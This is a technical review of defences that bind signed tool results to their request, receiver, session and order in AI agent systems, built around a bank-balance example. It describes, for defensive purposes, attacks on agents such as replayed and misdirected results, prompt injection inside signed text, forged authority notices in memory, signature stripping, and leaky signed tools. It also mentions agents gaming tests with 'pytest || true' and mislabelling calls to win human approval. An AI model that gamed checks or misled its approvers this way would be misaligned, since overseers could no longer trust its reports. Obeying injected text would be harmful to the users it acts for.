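*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a genuine result comes from the wrong task. In the opening example, one task checks order 1837 while another is supposed to cancel order 2941. The second task receives the status of order 1837, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

They ran eight models in three agent frameworks on seven kinds of task, usually with ten trials per combination. On average, 64.9% of trials ended with a wrong change in the test environment. The average was 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the framework made little difference.

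The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. In the email case that the paper prints, the user's instruction lets the agent act on any approved object already visible in the session if its own check is still running, so an agent that uses the wrong approval is partly following instructions.

Labelling a result as old doesn't reliably stop a model from acting on it. In one variation, the result carried fields that marked it as very old, and GPT-5.5 still acted on it in six of ten trials. When a gateway outside the model compared call identifiers, the old result never reached the model.

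Zhi and colleagues also tried a simpler check, comparing only the name of the object. It stopped an approval for one file from counting for another, but when an approval for the same file was delivered a second time, the agent shared that file again. Comparing account numbers would have the same weakness, since the 10:00 and 10:04 balances both belong to account 17.

### A result delivered to another agent

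Each agent usually has its own cache. Suppose the bank signs a result for the invoice agent, and the attacker delivers it to a purchasing agent that trusts the same bank key. The purchasing agent's cache has no entry for `k7Q2`, so the nonce check passes.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, present a design that records how agents of different companies delegate work to each other. They state that a stored list of nonces stops a replay at one verifier, and they leave replay across verifiers outside their model. A cache shared by all agents would stop the second acceptance, but the attacker could deliver the result to the wrong agent first. Separate companies would also have to run that cache together.

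More simply, the bank can sign the name of the intended receiver, and each verifier can compare that name with its own. PCM makes this comparison before the replay check. If a verifier hasn't been given its own name, it reports the receiver check as skipped, and Ghosh allows such a verdict to be used only for an audit, never as grounds for acting.

Misdirection can also happen by accident. Zhi and colleagues cite CVE-2026-25536, a flaw in MCP's official TypeScript SDK that could send one client's correct response to another client because the two shared state on the server. If the signature covered the intended receiver, the second client could reject the response, although it could still read the data.

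### How sign-c binds a response

Luo and colleagues' sign-c combines several of these fields. For each model response, the gateway signs a binding that the shim beside the agent checks:

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | What the attacker can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The session | Deliver a response from another conversation |
| *t* | The turn within the session | Deliver a response held back from an earlier turn |
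| *q* | The request | |
| *c* | The part of the response that the agent executes | |
| κ | The canonical form, which removes harmless formatting differences | |
| H(κ(*q*)) | Hash of the request | Deliver the response to a different request |
| H(κ(*c*)) | Hash of the executed part | Change a tool call |
| ⟨ ⟩ | One list under one signature | Combine the turn of one response with the content of another |

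Let *q′* and *c′* be the request and response as the shim has them, σ the signature and *pk* the gateway's public key. The shim lets the agent act only if

Vrfy*ₚₖ*(*b*, σ) = 1 and *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q′*)), H(κ(*c′*))⟩

The first condition is that the signature is valid. In the second, *s* and *t* must be the session and turn the shim is waiting for. If the shim copied them from the message, the comparison would always succeed. When the test fails, the shim's error message shows whether the tool call was rewritten, the request was changed or the turn was replayed, as Luo and colleagues specify.

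A shim that handles one turn at a time needs no nonce cache, because it only has to remember the current *s* and *t*. This works only if each turn number is used once. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so if the runtime retries a request under the same turn number, there may be two different responses that both pass the shim's check. The relay could then choose which one to deliver. Giving each retry a new turn number prevents this.

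The request hash is also weak because the published definition of κ, read literally, leaves out a request's text. Every user's first question would therefore have the same H(κ(*q*)).

A bank could use the same form for tool results, with the tool call as *q* and the whole result as *c*. An agent often makes several calls in one turn, so *t* would have to number the calls.

### A nonce that permits one call

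Binding can also protect the call itself. Chio's *execution_nonce.rs* is part of the source code for the kernel, the program that decides whether an agent may call a tool. After the kernel approves a call but before the call runs, an attacker could use the approval for a different call. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

To close it, the kernel can attach a signed, single-use nonce to each approval. The signature also covers five fields:

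| Field | In the bank example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The public key of the invoice agent |
| Capability | The identifier of the permission that allows the call |
| Server | The bank's tool server |
| Tool | The balance query |
| Parameter hash | SHA-256 of the canonical arguments, here account 17 |

The tool server has to present the nonce before it runs the call. The verification function checks the format, the expiry time (30 seconds after issue by default), the five fields and the signature. It marks the nonce as used only after these checks. An approval for account 17 fails for account 18 because the parameter hash differs, and a second attempt for account 17 fails because the nonce is already in the store.

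By default the store holds 16,384 nonces, enough for about 546 calls a second over 30 seconds. The whole feature is off by default, and the kernel issues no nonces while it is off.

The nonce shows that the kernel approved a call but does not verify what the tool returned, so a relay could still deliver the wrong balance afterwards. A tool server could extend the protection by signing the nonce's identifier together with its result. The runtime could then compare that identifier with the nonce the kernel issued for the call to check that the result belongs to this agent, tool and account.

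### A record moved into another chain

Sometimes the context of a result is the chain of work that led to it. In Liu and Yu's setting, one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, which may delegate part of it again. Each company's runtime signs a record of what its agent released and of the record before it, called the parent. An attacker can edit the resulting chain in four ways, even if he can't forge a signature:

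- insert a record that has no genuine parent;
- cut out a record in the middle and join the ends;
- move a valid record from one chain into another;
- change an earlier record after later ones refer to it.

The third is closest to the misuse of a bank balance. Suppose the chain for invoice 5 contains a signed record that the account can cover the payment. An attacker copies this record into the chain for invoice 6, although nobody checked the account for that invoice. The record is unchanged, so its signature is still valid.

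The protection is a signed hash of the parent:

prev_hash = SHA-256(canonical form of the parent)

The moved record still contains the hash of its old parent. The verifier hashes the new parent, gets a different value and rejects the chain. If the hash is unsigned, the attacker can recompute it, and all four edits succeed.

Liu and Yu also describe a version in which companies sign each record separately, without a parent hash. It fails when someone cuts out a middle record, because the remaining records are still valid on their own. Their table lists this version as resisting a moved record, which is hard to understand, since a moved record is also valid on its own.

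In Liu and Yu's tests, the verifiers for three designs with signed links rejected all 27,000 invalid chains. Liu and Yu wrote both the edits and the rules, so they rightly present this result as a check that the program follows its rules.

The designs differ when an attacker has stolen the key of the company that received the task. In two of them, the attacker can sign a new record that names any visible record as its parent, because only the receiving company signs the link. The third also requires the parent record's company to sign the link, so it rejects the false one. That company then has to be online whenever its agent delegates work.

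The parent hash does not establish the order of one agent's outputs. A record can carry a signed label such as `per_tool_call`, but the prototype has no call or session identifiers and no sequence numbers. Liu and Yu say a deployment must add session and sequence fields before anyone claims it can detect outputs that were reordered or moved between sessions.

### A nonce sent with the request

For a tool that answers requests, a nonce that the runtime chooses can do much of this work. If *N* is the nonce `z9Fm` from the 10:04 request, the bank computes

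*D_q* = H(κ({tool, arguments, *N*}))

and signs *D_q* together with the digest of the result. The runtime accepts the reply only if *D_q* belongs to an open request, which it then closes.

No result signed before 10:04 contains *N*, so the one the relay held back fails this check.

The runtime can also bound the signature's age without comparing clocks. If it sent the request at *T*₀ and the reply arrived at *T*₁, the bank signed in between, so the signature is at most *T*₁ − *T*₀ old. A relay can still delay the answer to the current request, but a deadline of, say, ten seconds limits that delay. The balance can be older than the signature if the bank read it from an older copy before signing.

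#### Why the nonce alone is not enough

The relay can read *N*. If the bank signed only the nonce and the result, the relay could move *N* from the request about account 18 to a request about account 17 and receive a signed balance with the right nonce. Because *D_q* also covers the arguments, the runtime would detect the change.

AEX also hashes the nonce with the request, and a client that computes a different hash reports a request mismatch. But the nonce is optional, and without it the answer from 10:00 also matches the identical question asked at 10:04. Guan recommends combining nonces with a time limit or a record kept by the verifier. A list of open requests is one such record.

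The answer to some requests depends on who asks. Suppose a tool called `my_balance` takes no arguments and looks up the caller's own account. A relay operator with an account at the same bank could send the agent's request, including its nonce, under his own login. The bank would then sign his balance along with the correct *D_q*. To prevent this, the bank should also sign the identity of the caller it authenticated, and the runtime should check that the signed identity is the runtime's own.

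#### What it costs

At 100 requests a second and two seconds per reply, the list of open requests holds about 200 entries, compared with 30,000 in a cache with a 300-second window. If a restart erases the list, the runtime rejects the outstanding replies and accepts no old results.

This adds work for the tool, which has to make a new signature for every request. A supplier, for example, could not sign its price list once in the morning and let gateways serve copies all day.

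### Where a cache is still needed

A bank may send an agent an unrequested notice that customer 8 has paid 5000 euros. The agent hasn't sent a nonce, so it needs a cache to recognise a second copy of the notice.

PCM is built for messages of this kind. Its receivers check messages offline, without first exchanging a challenge with the sender. A refund request, for example, can carry a permission that expires after an hour. The receiver compares the expiry time with the signing time, so that a later audit gives the same result. Ghosh points out that a captured request would therefore stay valid forever if the receiver kept no replay state.

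An agent can also treat the notice as a hint and ask the bank, with a fresh nonce, whether the payment exists. It still has to record the payment's own number, or two notices of the same payment could lead to two genuine confirmations and two credits.

A dishonest sender could also forward a genuine receipt to a third party and use it to support two claims. Suppose the invoice agent passes the bank's signed reply to an accounting agent as evidence. The accounting agent didn't choose the nonce `z9Fm`, so the nonce doesn't show that the reply is recent. The accounting agent needs its own record of receipts it has already counted. The signed receiver doesn't help either, because it names the invoice agent. The sender can put the receipt inside a new signed message addressed to the accounting agent, which shows who forwarded it and to whom.

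Some verifiers, such as a gateway that checks results for many runtimes or a worker that takes results from a queue, have no list of open requests. They could share the list, or the runtime could compute each nonce as a MAC over the request and the time, using a key that the workers also hold. A worker given the request and the time can then recompute the nonce to check that it is genuine. A second copy would pass the same check, so the workers would still need a shared cache of used nonces.

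### Results out of order, and results that never arrive

Suppose the bank sends a notice whenever the balance changes, one for 1200 euros at 10:00 and one for 200 euros at 10:02. A relay delivers the second notice first. Both notices are new to the cache and recent enough to be accepted, so an agent that trusts the last one to arrive will think the balance is 1200 euros.

The bank can number its notices to this agent and sign the numbers. Once the verifier has accepted notice 42, it can refuse notice 41 or file it as older. The numbers also reveal gaps, since a verifier that receives only notices 41 and 43 can tell that 42 is missing. Signed timestamps would also give the order, as long as the bank's clock never runs backwards, but the times 10:00 and 10:02 don't show whether there was a notice in between. The bank needs a separate counter for each receiver, because with one counter for all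 customers, each receiver would normally see gaps.

Each notice can contain the hash of the previous notice instead of a number. This fixes the content of the history as well as its order. If the bank sent two agents different versions of a shared notice, the agents could find out by comparing the hashes in their next notices. But the verifier can't check how notice 43 fits until it has notice 42.

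Replies can arrive in the wrong order too. If the agent has two open requests for the same balance, each reply matches its own request, but the one that arrives second may contain the older balance. The runtime should sort these replies by the bank's signed timestamp or sequence number.

A counter can also count changes to an object instead of messages. In one defence that Zhi and colleagues tested, a gateway raises an object's counter after every relevant change, such as a revoked approval, and rejects any action based on a result with an older count. This defence blocked every outdated result in their tests with GPT-5.5. It works for files that the gateway controls, but a gateway that doesn't see every payment from account 17 can't keep a correct counter for that account's balance.

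#### What a missing message can hide

If the relay drops notice 42, the verifier detects the gap when notice 43 arrives. But if the relay also drops every later notice, the verifier has no gap to detect, and the agent keeps treating notice 41 as current until the relay delivers a later one.

The chains in Liu and Yu's design have the same limit. Each record contains a signed count of its ancestors, and the verifier rejects a chain with too few records. If someone removes the last record, however, the shorter chain still matches the count in its new last record.

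No field in a message can reveal that the message is missing, so the verifier must have some other reason to expect it. In sign-c, a relay that refuses to forward a response causes a visible failure because the shim is waiting for it. A bank that sends unrequested notices could create a similar expectation by promising to send a signed status every minute that includes the number of the latest notice. Silence for more than a minute would then count as a fault, and the agent could stop making payments until it hears from the bank again.

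A sender can also leave out evidence. In PCM, the sending agent chooses which signed records to attach to its message, and Ghosh states that PCM does not provide proof of absence. An agent can attach a genuine record showing that software tests passed and omit a later one showing that the same tests failed. Every record it sends is authentic, and the receiver does not expect another. To find the later record, the receiver would have to ask someone other than the sender for the latest test result, with a fresh nonce in the request.

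## What remains when the signer is wrong or the check is bypassed?

An agent can be misled even when every check described so far works as intended. The bank's tool may have signed something false, harmful or out of date, and no change to the verifier would help. False data may also reach the model by a route where the developer has left signatures unchecked.

### When the tool signs a false balance

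An attacker who controls the bank's tool can sign a false balance of 9200 euros and include the agent's nonce, and the verifier will accept it. Sharif's MCPS draft distinguishes provenance (where a result came from) from safety, which a signature can't establish.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) shows that signed tool software can still leak data. The publisher of an MCP server can sign each release, and the agent's host can pin the publisher's key, accepting only releases signed with it. The researchers built a text-recognition tool that does its job but also contains a hidden routine. The routine keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and adds it to the request when a later call sends an invoice to an approved recognition service. The publisher's signature covers the hidden routine along with the rest of the code.

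Aun and colleagues tested the tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and network addresses a tool can reach. In its strongest configuration, the defence blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial, but the hidden routine leaked data in every trial under all seven configurations. Each configuration had only three trials, but the result follows from the design, since the routine sent the data to an address that the policy allowed. They also generated 91 variants of such tools. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted address.

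Their remedy, germline execution, runs each call in disposable copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may receive. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs, while the defences they compared it with leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. This limits what a malicious tool can disclose, but the tool can still return false answers, such as a wrong balance when given only an account number.

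The agent needs a second source to guard against false answers. It could compare the bank's balance with the company's own ledger and ask a person about any large difference. The sources have to be independent, because two gateways that read the same bank database would repeat the same error.

### Who wrote the signed content?

A signer often signs content that someone else supplied. In PCM, the signer runs outside the agent and logs the agent's tool calls. It marks a result T1 if the agent reported it, and T2 if a separate gateway or executor ran the call and reported what happened. The signer bases this mark on the authenticated connection, so an agent can't upgrade its own report by writing "T2" in it.

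Ghosh marks each claim in a message as proven, unproven or failed. T1 records never prove a claim, however many the agent collects. If an agent reports that it queried the bank and found 9200 euros, the signed record shows only that the agent reported this.

Even an accurate T2 record can prove very little. A coding agent might run `pytest || true`, which reports success whether or not the tests pass, and an honest executor would record that success. PCM therefore rejects claims based on such commands and accepts only plain commands that begin with one of 42 listed test runners. Some of these runners have options that select no tests and still report success, so Ghosh also requires the receiver to compare the exact command with the ones it accepts.

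An agent can also choose misleading names for its own calls. For example, it could give a file-read request the name `refund-81-approved` and ask a person to approve it. Under an early draft of PCM, that approval would have supported a claim that the person approved `refund-81-approved`. The published version requires linked records of what the person was deciding on, and a receiver can require that the approval match the present request.

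A signer may know that some fields of a result are correct and only pass on others. A bank knows an account's balance, but the payer wrote the reference text on an incoming payment. The bank's signature on that text shows only that the bank reported it.

### Signed text that contains instructions

A payer could write an instruction to the agent in the reference field, hoping the model will follow it. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in data a model reads. A tool that fetches web pages has the same problem. It signs the page exactly as received, including any hidden instructions, and the verifier correctly finds that the result is intact, recent and from the right tool.

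A signature can increase the danger if developers treat "signed" as "safe to obey". *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a similar case with agents that could delete files. A monitor outside the model checked signed records before the model read them and compared each deletion with the scope of a permission token. In 31 of 42 trials, an intermediary with a valid token got the agent to delete files within that scope. The token permitted these deletions, so the monitor had no basis for blocking them.

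Developers therefore have to decide separately who wrote a text and what it may cause the agent to do. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, attach a signed policy to each instruction. When the agent derives a new instruction from an earlier one, the system computes the new policy as follows:

*A*_child = *A*_parent ∩ *A*_tool ∩ *A*_org
*D*_child = *D*_parent ∪ *D*_tool ∪ *D*_org

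A derived instruction's set of allowed resources, *A*, is the intersection of the sets allowed by the earlier instruction, the tool and the organisation. Its set of denied resources, *D*, is the union of the sets they deny. Each source can remove resources from *A* or add them to *D*, but not the reverse, so a derived instruction never gains permissions. If the user's request allowed only a balance query, text in a payment reference could not add permission to make a transfer.

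The text could still cause harm within the agent's existing permissions. An agent allowed to pay invoices could be persuaded to pay the wrong one. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their scheme does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

### Genuine records that are out of date

Even without an attack, a balance can change between when the bank signs it and when the agent uses it. The only false claims PCM accepted in Ghosh's benchmark were also based on outdated records, such as a test pass that a later failure had overturned.

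A shorter freshness window narrows this gap but can't close it. The bank can close it by checking the balance as part of the payment itself and refusing the payment if there isn't enough money. The agent then uses the signed balance only for planning.

A receiver that has the object can check its current state directly. For example, PCM lets an agent prove that it wrote a file with a certain digest. A receiver that holds the file can hash it and compare the digests, which would reveal any later change. The receiver can't check a bank balance this way, because it doesn't hold the account.

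Permissions also become outdated. If a manager approves refunds at 10:00 and changes her mind at 10:10, PCM cannot revoke the permission. It stays valid until it expires, up to 24 hours after the signer issued it. For large refunds, the receiver could ask the manager again.

### When the signature is missing

A relay that can't forge the bank's signature may remove it and deliver the balance of 9200 euros unsigned. This attack, called signature stripping, works if the verifier checks signatures only on messages that have them, a tempting policy while a company is introducing signatures one tool at a time.

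The relay controls the message, so the verifier can't tell from the message whether it should have a signature. The verifier needs this information in advance, which an operator can provide by recording that the bank's tool signs every result with a particular key and algorithm. The verifier then rejects anything else that claims to come from the bank. In Dhekne's tests of stored models, the verifier rejected an unsigned replacement for this reason. The setting should come from the operator, not from the first message, because a relay might have been there from the start.

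In PCM, a schema can require evidence, such as a person's approval for a refund. If the evidence is missing, PCM normally returns "accept-unproven", meaning that no check failed but something rests on the sender's word. A developer who treats this verdict as a plain acceptance loses the protection. Strict mode rejects the message instead and is the better setting for an agent that can spend money.

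Strict rejection makes key changes harder. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) describes a gateway that refuses a whole prompt if the signature on any part is missing or invalid. One tool with a misconfigured key could stop the agent's task. Peh recommends replacing service keys every 30 to 90 days, with an overlap in which verifiers accept both the old and new keys. Without the overlap, legitimate results would fail verification, and an operator under pressure might turn the check off.

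After rejecting a result, the runtime should give the model a fixed error message. Passing on the result with a warning would still put any false balance or injected instructions in the model's context.

### Unsigned channels beside the signed one

An attacker who can't change the signed balance may be able to put a false one elsewhere in the model's context. Protection covers every channel only if all text that could affect the agent's decision goes through a suitable check.

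| Other source of a balance | Why the bank's signature doesn't protect it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | The tool may sign only successful results | Sign errors as well |
| A tool description | The runtime loads it before the first call | Pin its digest after a review |
| Text beside a signed message | The text is outside the signed part | Keep it out of the model's context |
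| Another agent's summary | The bank did not write it | Request the bank's signed result |
| The agent's memory | The model wrote the note | Return to the signed result before paying |

PCM itself has this problem when it is sent over A2A. A PCM message is one part of a larger A2A message, and Ghosh notes that its signature doesn't cover the other parts. The PCM part could contain a validly signed balance of 1200 euros while ordinary text in another part gives 9200. If the runtime passes both to the model, the successful signature check applies only to the first figure.

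The runtime is safer if it builds the context only from an approved list of sources. If the developer forgets to list a source, the agent will lack some data, which someone is likely to notice. With a list of blocked sources, the same mistake would let unchecked text through.

The check also has to run whether or not the agent cooperates. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, which automatically scans shell commands before they run in some coding programs. But to link changed files to the project's requirements, it relies on the agent to call a tracking tool. An agent influenced by injected text could edit a file without calling the tool, and the system would flag the change only later. A signature-checking tool that the model can choose not to call would have the same weakness.

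### Who can reach the key?

Rel(AI)Build also protects its record of installed agent configurations with an HMAC. By default, it derives the key from the path of the record file on the same machine. Madatha says this detects accidental edits and merge conflicts, but that a malicious process running as the same user can read the key and forge a valid HMAC. The system doesn't yet support a stronger organisational key.

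This is a serious limitation for tool results because coding agents often run commands with the user's access rights. If the runtime keeps its signing key in a file the user can read, an agent that follows injected instructions may be able to read it too. The agent could then forge bank results that pass every signature check.

A shared MAC key creates a similar risk even if nobody steals it, because any agent that can check the bank's results can also forge results that the other agents would accept. The bank can avoid this by using a separate MAC key for each agent or by switching to digital signatures.

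In PCM, only the signer holds private keys, which prevents agents from impersonating each other. Ghosh suggests running the signer as a different user, on a different machine or in a separate trust domain. The signer sets the time and nonce itself and refuses to sign a message in another agent's name. But it doesn't check a message's claims, so an agent can still get a lie signed under its own name. The rule about T1 records deals with such lies.

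The damage from a stolen key also depends on how many things it can sign. Peh recommends separate keys for different levels of trust, so that a thief with the key for partly trusted data couldn't sign system instructions. The paper's prototype used a single key for everything.

PCM's stated guarantees to receivers don't cover a compromised signer or a leaked key. Outside witnesses can help a little by countersigning the state of the signer's log, which makes it possible to detect a signer that shows different histories to different receivers. However, they can't verify that a recorded balance was true.

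Public keys need to be valid and protected from replacement. Many libraries will accept a forged signature on any message for a few defective Ed25519 public keys. PCM verifiers reject these keys even if an operator has added one to the trusted list.

### Changes after the check

Once the verifier has accepted the balance, the model may copy it into notes and summaries. The bank's signature doesn't cover these copies or another agent's paraphrase.

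Rajagopalan and Rao protect an agent's stored context with a hash chain:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ σₙ ‖ result)

*H*ₙ is the digest of the history so far, σₙ is the signature on the tool call, and ‖ denotes concatenation. As with AEX's hash chain, changing any entry changes the later digests.

Computing the digests requires no secret key, so someone who could rewrite the whole store could change a result and recompute the later digests. In this design the tool also signs each result, so a verifier that checks those signatures would detect the change. Storing the latest digest separately would also help.

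Neither measure detects a false note that the model wrote during an authorised call. A note that states an amount should therefore include the identifier of the bank's signed result. Before a payment, the runtime can load that result, check its signature and digest again, and take the amount from it.

Many document search systems cut documents into pieces before storing them, and Peh advises developers to keep the trust rating with each piece. But a piece, like a shortened result, no longer matches the original signature, so the program that cuts the document has to verify the original first and then sign each piece.

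### Why the model can't be the verifier

To check a signature on its own, a model would have to do long, exact calculations on large numbers, but it produces text by predicting likely continuations. If it calls a program to do the calculations, that program is the verifier, and the runtime can run it every time, whether or not the model calls it.

A more basic problem is that the model receives instructions, memory and tool results as one sequence of text, and a web page can contain the same words, "signature verified", as the runtime's own notice. Leong points out that the host program, not the attacker, assigns each message's role, but a claim of authority inside a tool result is only more text from the attacker.

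Leong put a forged deletion notice in an agent's memory next to a genuine instruction to preserve the files. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial. When the notice did not claim authority, they called it in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively.

These are worst-case figures for one wording and a system prompt that did not forbid deletion. In a broader test of 50 wordings on 29 model endpoints, the average was 1.21% under the scoring rule fixed in advance. It rose to 12.9% when attempts to delete a parent folder also counted, a rule Leong chose after seeing the data. The models also often obeyed ordinary text. In another test, all ten endpoints carried out a casual deletion request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

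Asking the model to inspect the notice first was an unreliable safeguard. Two judges found that GPT-4.1-mini identified the authority claim as fabricated in at most 1 of 150 responses.

Leong also examined the internal activations of four open-weight models. A simple classifier used these activations to identify a text's source with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance when the role markers and delimiters were removed. The activations therefore seem to reflect a source's formatting, which is much less useful than knowing whether to trust the source.

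### Marks in the prompt and checks outside it

Some designs add security marks to the text the model reads. Peh wraps each part of a prompt in a tag called a fence, which states the content's type and trust rating and carries a signature over the content and these details. A gateway outside the model checks the signatures. The model then reads the ratings, along with instructions never to follow commands in an untrusted fence.

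Peh tested this on restaurant reviews in which an injected line demanded a rating of 100. Without fences, 260 of 300 attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With fences and the added instructions, none of 300 did. The signatures can't explain the difference, because the injected line was inside a correctly signed fence marked as untrusted. Peh also didn't test the instructions alone or with unsigned tags, so it's unclear how much the fences contributed. The signature check was relevant in only one test, in which the gateway rejected a forged fence.

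*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding security rules to the prompt and tagging each input with a short hash of it. An application can check the hash and reject an altered input before the model reads it. The paper lists the data that goes into the hash but specifies no secret key, so an attacker who knows that data could replace both the input and its hash. The tags and rules work only if the model follows them, and the paper notes that models may interpret them differently. It reports no experiments.

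Rajagopalan and Rao's "authenticated prompts" sound similar, but programs outside the model check them. Before a tool runs, an enforcement point verifies the signature on the call and checks the call against the policy. If either check fails, the tool doesn't run. Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection across six categories of attack with no false alarms, but their paper prints only one representative attack per category and leaves the full evaluation for a later version. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, and the prototype extends the MACAW platform. The design is plausible, but the detection figure needs independent confirmation.

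Leong's monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before they reached any model. The monitor applies fixed rules, and Leong describes this as a test of whether the program works correctly, not an estimate of how well it resists attackers who adapt. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one programming flaw, which Leong then fixed. The code isn't public, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

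| Design | Decided outside the model | Left to the model | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peh | Whether signatures are valid | Whether to respect the trust ratings | 300 injections with fences, one forged fence |
| Neelou and colleagues | Whether hashes match | Whether to follow the tags and rules | None |
| Rajagopalan and Rao | Whether signatures and policies allow a call | Which permitted call to make | Six attack categories, without full details |
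| Leong | Whether to admit a record and allow a deletion | Which permitted action to take | 750 invalid records, 42 trials with a valid token |

In another of Leong's experiments, 37 models called the deletion tool in an average of 45.2% of trials across four multi-turn scenarios. When a short notice replaced the unsigned content before the models read it, the average fell to 2.5%. The experiment simulated the admission check and did not include a working gate on the tool calls.

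An honest tool may sign a page that contains an injection, and removing the page doesn't help if the agent needs the rest of it. A mark such as "untrusted" may make the model less likely to obey the injected text. Leong found that such prompt-based defences worked on only some models, and that an adaptive attacker could get past them on vulnerable models. If the agent can make payments, the payment tool should therefore enforce its own limits on amounts and recipients.

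## How do published agent designs combine the pieces?

One signature has to cover the content hash, the nonce, the timestamp and the request details, because an attacker can replace anything it leaves out. Engineers often call a header that holds all of these a signed envelope.

### A minimal envelope

For the 10:00 balance, the bank's envelope could look like this:

```
signer:        bank
receiver:      invoice-agent
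request hash:  H(κ({tool, arguments, call identifier}))
result hash:   D₁₂₀₀
nonce:         k7Q2
time:          10:00:00
signature:     over the canonical form of the six fields above
```

The bank identifies the receiver from the login used to make the call. The runtime picks a random call identifier for each call and never reuses it.

Unrequested notices, such as the notice of customer 8's payment, have no request hash. The table shows what an attacker gains if a designer removes only one field.

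| Field removed | Answer to a request | Unrequested notice |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Nothing, if the runtime tries only the bank's key | Another trusted tool can write in the bank's name, unless the verifier checks which key matched |
| Receiver | A relay operator can send `my_balance` under his own login and pass on his own balance | He can deliver the notice to another agent |
| Request hash | He can deliver the 10:00 balance at 10:04, or the balance of account 18 for account 17 | Not applicable |
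| Result hash | He can change 1200 to 9200 | He can change the amount paid |
| Nonce | Nothing, if the runtime closes each request after one answer | He can deliver the notice twice, and the agent may credit the customer twice |
| Timestamp | Nothing, if each request has a deadline | He can hold the notice back for a year |
| Signature | He can write the whole envelope himself | He can write the whole envelope himself |

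An answer can omit three of the seven fields because the runtime has a record of where it sent each call, which calls are open and how long it has waited. It has no such record for a notice, so a notice needs the nonce and timestamp. A format for both kinds of message should include all seven fields.

### MCPS: signing every MCP message

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which a request carries a method and an ID number, and the response repeats the number. Sharif's MCPS adds a field called `mcps` to each message. The sender fills it in as follows:

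1. It puts the JSON-RPC message, without the `mcps` field, into canonical form and hashes it.
2. It writes a second JSON object with this hash, a random nonce, the time and the ID of its "passport".
3. It puts that object into canonical form and signs it.
4. It attaches the nonce, time, passport ID and signature to the message.

A passport is a signed document that links a public key to an agent's name and a web address. Any organisation may run a "Trust Authority" that issues passports, so the verifier's operator has to decide which authorities to trust. The passport ID identifies the signer, as the signer field does in the minimal envelope.

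Earlier drafts put the whole canonical message into the second object, so the sender had to write one piece of JSON as a string inside another. Because libraries escape such strings differently, Sharif replaced the message with its hash.

The draft applies to every message between two MCPS programs, including tool results, but its sample envelope and worked example show only requests. In the worked example, an agent signs a call to read a file, and the example ends before the server answers. A developer has to work out what a signed result looks like from the general rule.

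#### What ties a result to its request?

The sender hashes the complete message, so the signature on a result covers the JSON-RPC ID. If the runtime is waiting for call 42, it can reject a signed answer to call 41. The request is signed separately, so the bank can detect whether a relay has changed account 18 to account 17.

This works within one session. But if the numbering restarts when the agent reconnects, a relay that withheld the answer to the old call 3 could deliver it as the answer to the new call 3. Under the default settings, that answer could be up to six minutes old.

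The signed values also don't include a receiver. If two agents are both waiting for the same bank to answer call 3, a relay can swap the answers. The web address in a client's passport prevents the equivalent attack on requests, because it identifies the server the passport is for, and any other server must reject it. The bank's passport identifies only the bank, so it doesn't protect answers in the same way.

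MCPS has an optional fifth value, called a channel binding, which both programs compute from their shared TLS connection. Each connection has a different value, so the binding would stop both of these attacks. But the check would also fail for an authorised gateway, which has one connection to the agent and another to the bank, so an operator who needs a gateway must leave the option off. A simpler fix would be for the server to sign the client's passport ID and the hash of the signed request along with each result.

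#### Agreeing to use signatures

Programs without MCPS ignore the extra field, so a company can introduce MCPS gradually. When two programs connect, they announce whether they support MCPS and which of five trust levels they require. The levels range from 0, which requires no checks, to 4, which requires both programs to prove their identity and check that the other's passport has not been revoked.

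Each side then signs a hash of both announcements. If a relay lowered the trust level in one of them, the hashes would differ and the connection would end. Sharif compares this step to the message that ends a TLS handshake.

The comparison fails if the relay removes MCPS from both announcements, because neither program then detects the other's support and neither sends a signed hash. Under the draft's rules, the client either continues at level 0 or disconnects, depending on the minimum level its operator has set. Protection against downgrading therefore depends on that setting, and an agent that makes payments should never accept level 0.

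#### How finished is it?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) status page listed no RFC stream for Sharif's first version, from March 2026, meaning that no group had taken it up for publication. The August revision mentions a reference implementation of MCPS with 75 tests in Node.js and 53 in Python, but the draft doesn't report any production use.

Sharif's draft requires signatures of exactly 64 bytes and rules out DER, an older variable-length format. But its sample signatures begin with `MEUC` or `MEQC`, the opening characters of a DER signature in base64. A developer who followed the samples' format would produce signatures that a correct verifier rejects.

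### AttestMCP: a shared secret for each server

Maloyan and Namiot's AttestMCP adds a similar block to each MCP message, containing a server identifier, a timestamp, a nonce and an HMAC. The client keeps the list of nonces, which suits tool results because the client receives them.

Maloyan and Namiot don't specify which fields the HMAC covers. They write that it ties the content to the server's identity, but it must also cover the time and nonce to stop replays.

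A company such as Anthropic or Cursor issues each server a certificate that lists what the server is allowed to do. The sample certificate contains no key, and a relay could copy it, so the client would need another way to learn which HMAC key it shares with the real bank. A certificate with a public key would solve this problem and let the server use digital signatures.

The design has three modes for handling unsigned messages from a server: accept them with a warning, ask the user, or reject them. If a server has signed before and then stops, the client warns the user. A warning is little help when an agent works unattended, so the invoice agent should reject unsigned messages.

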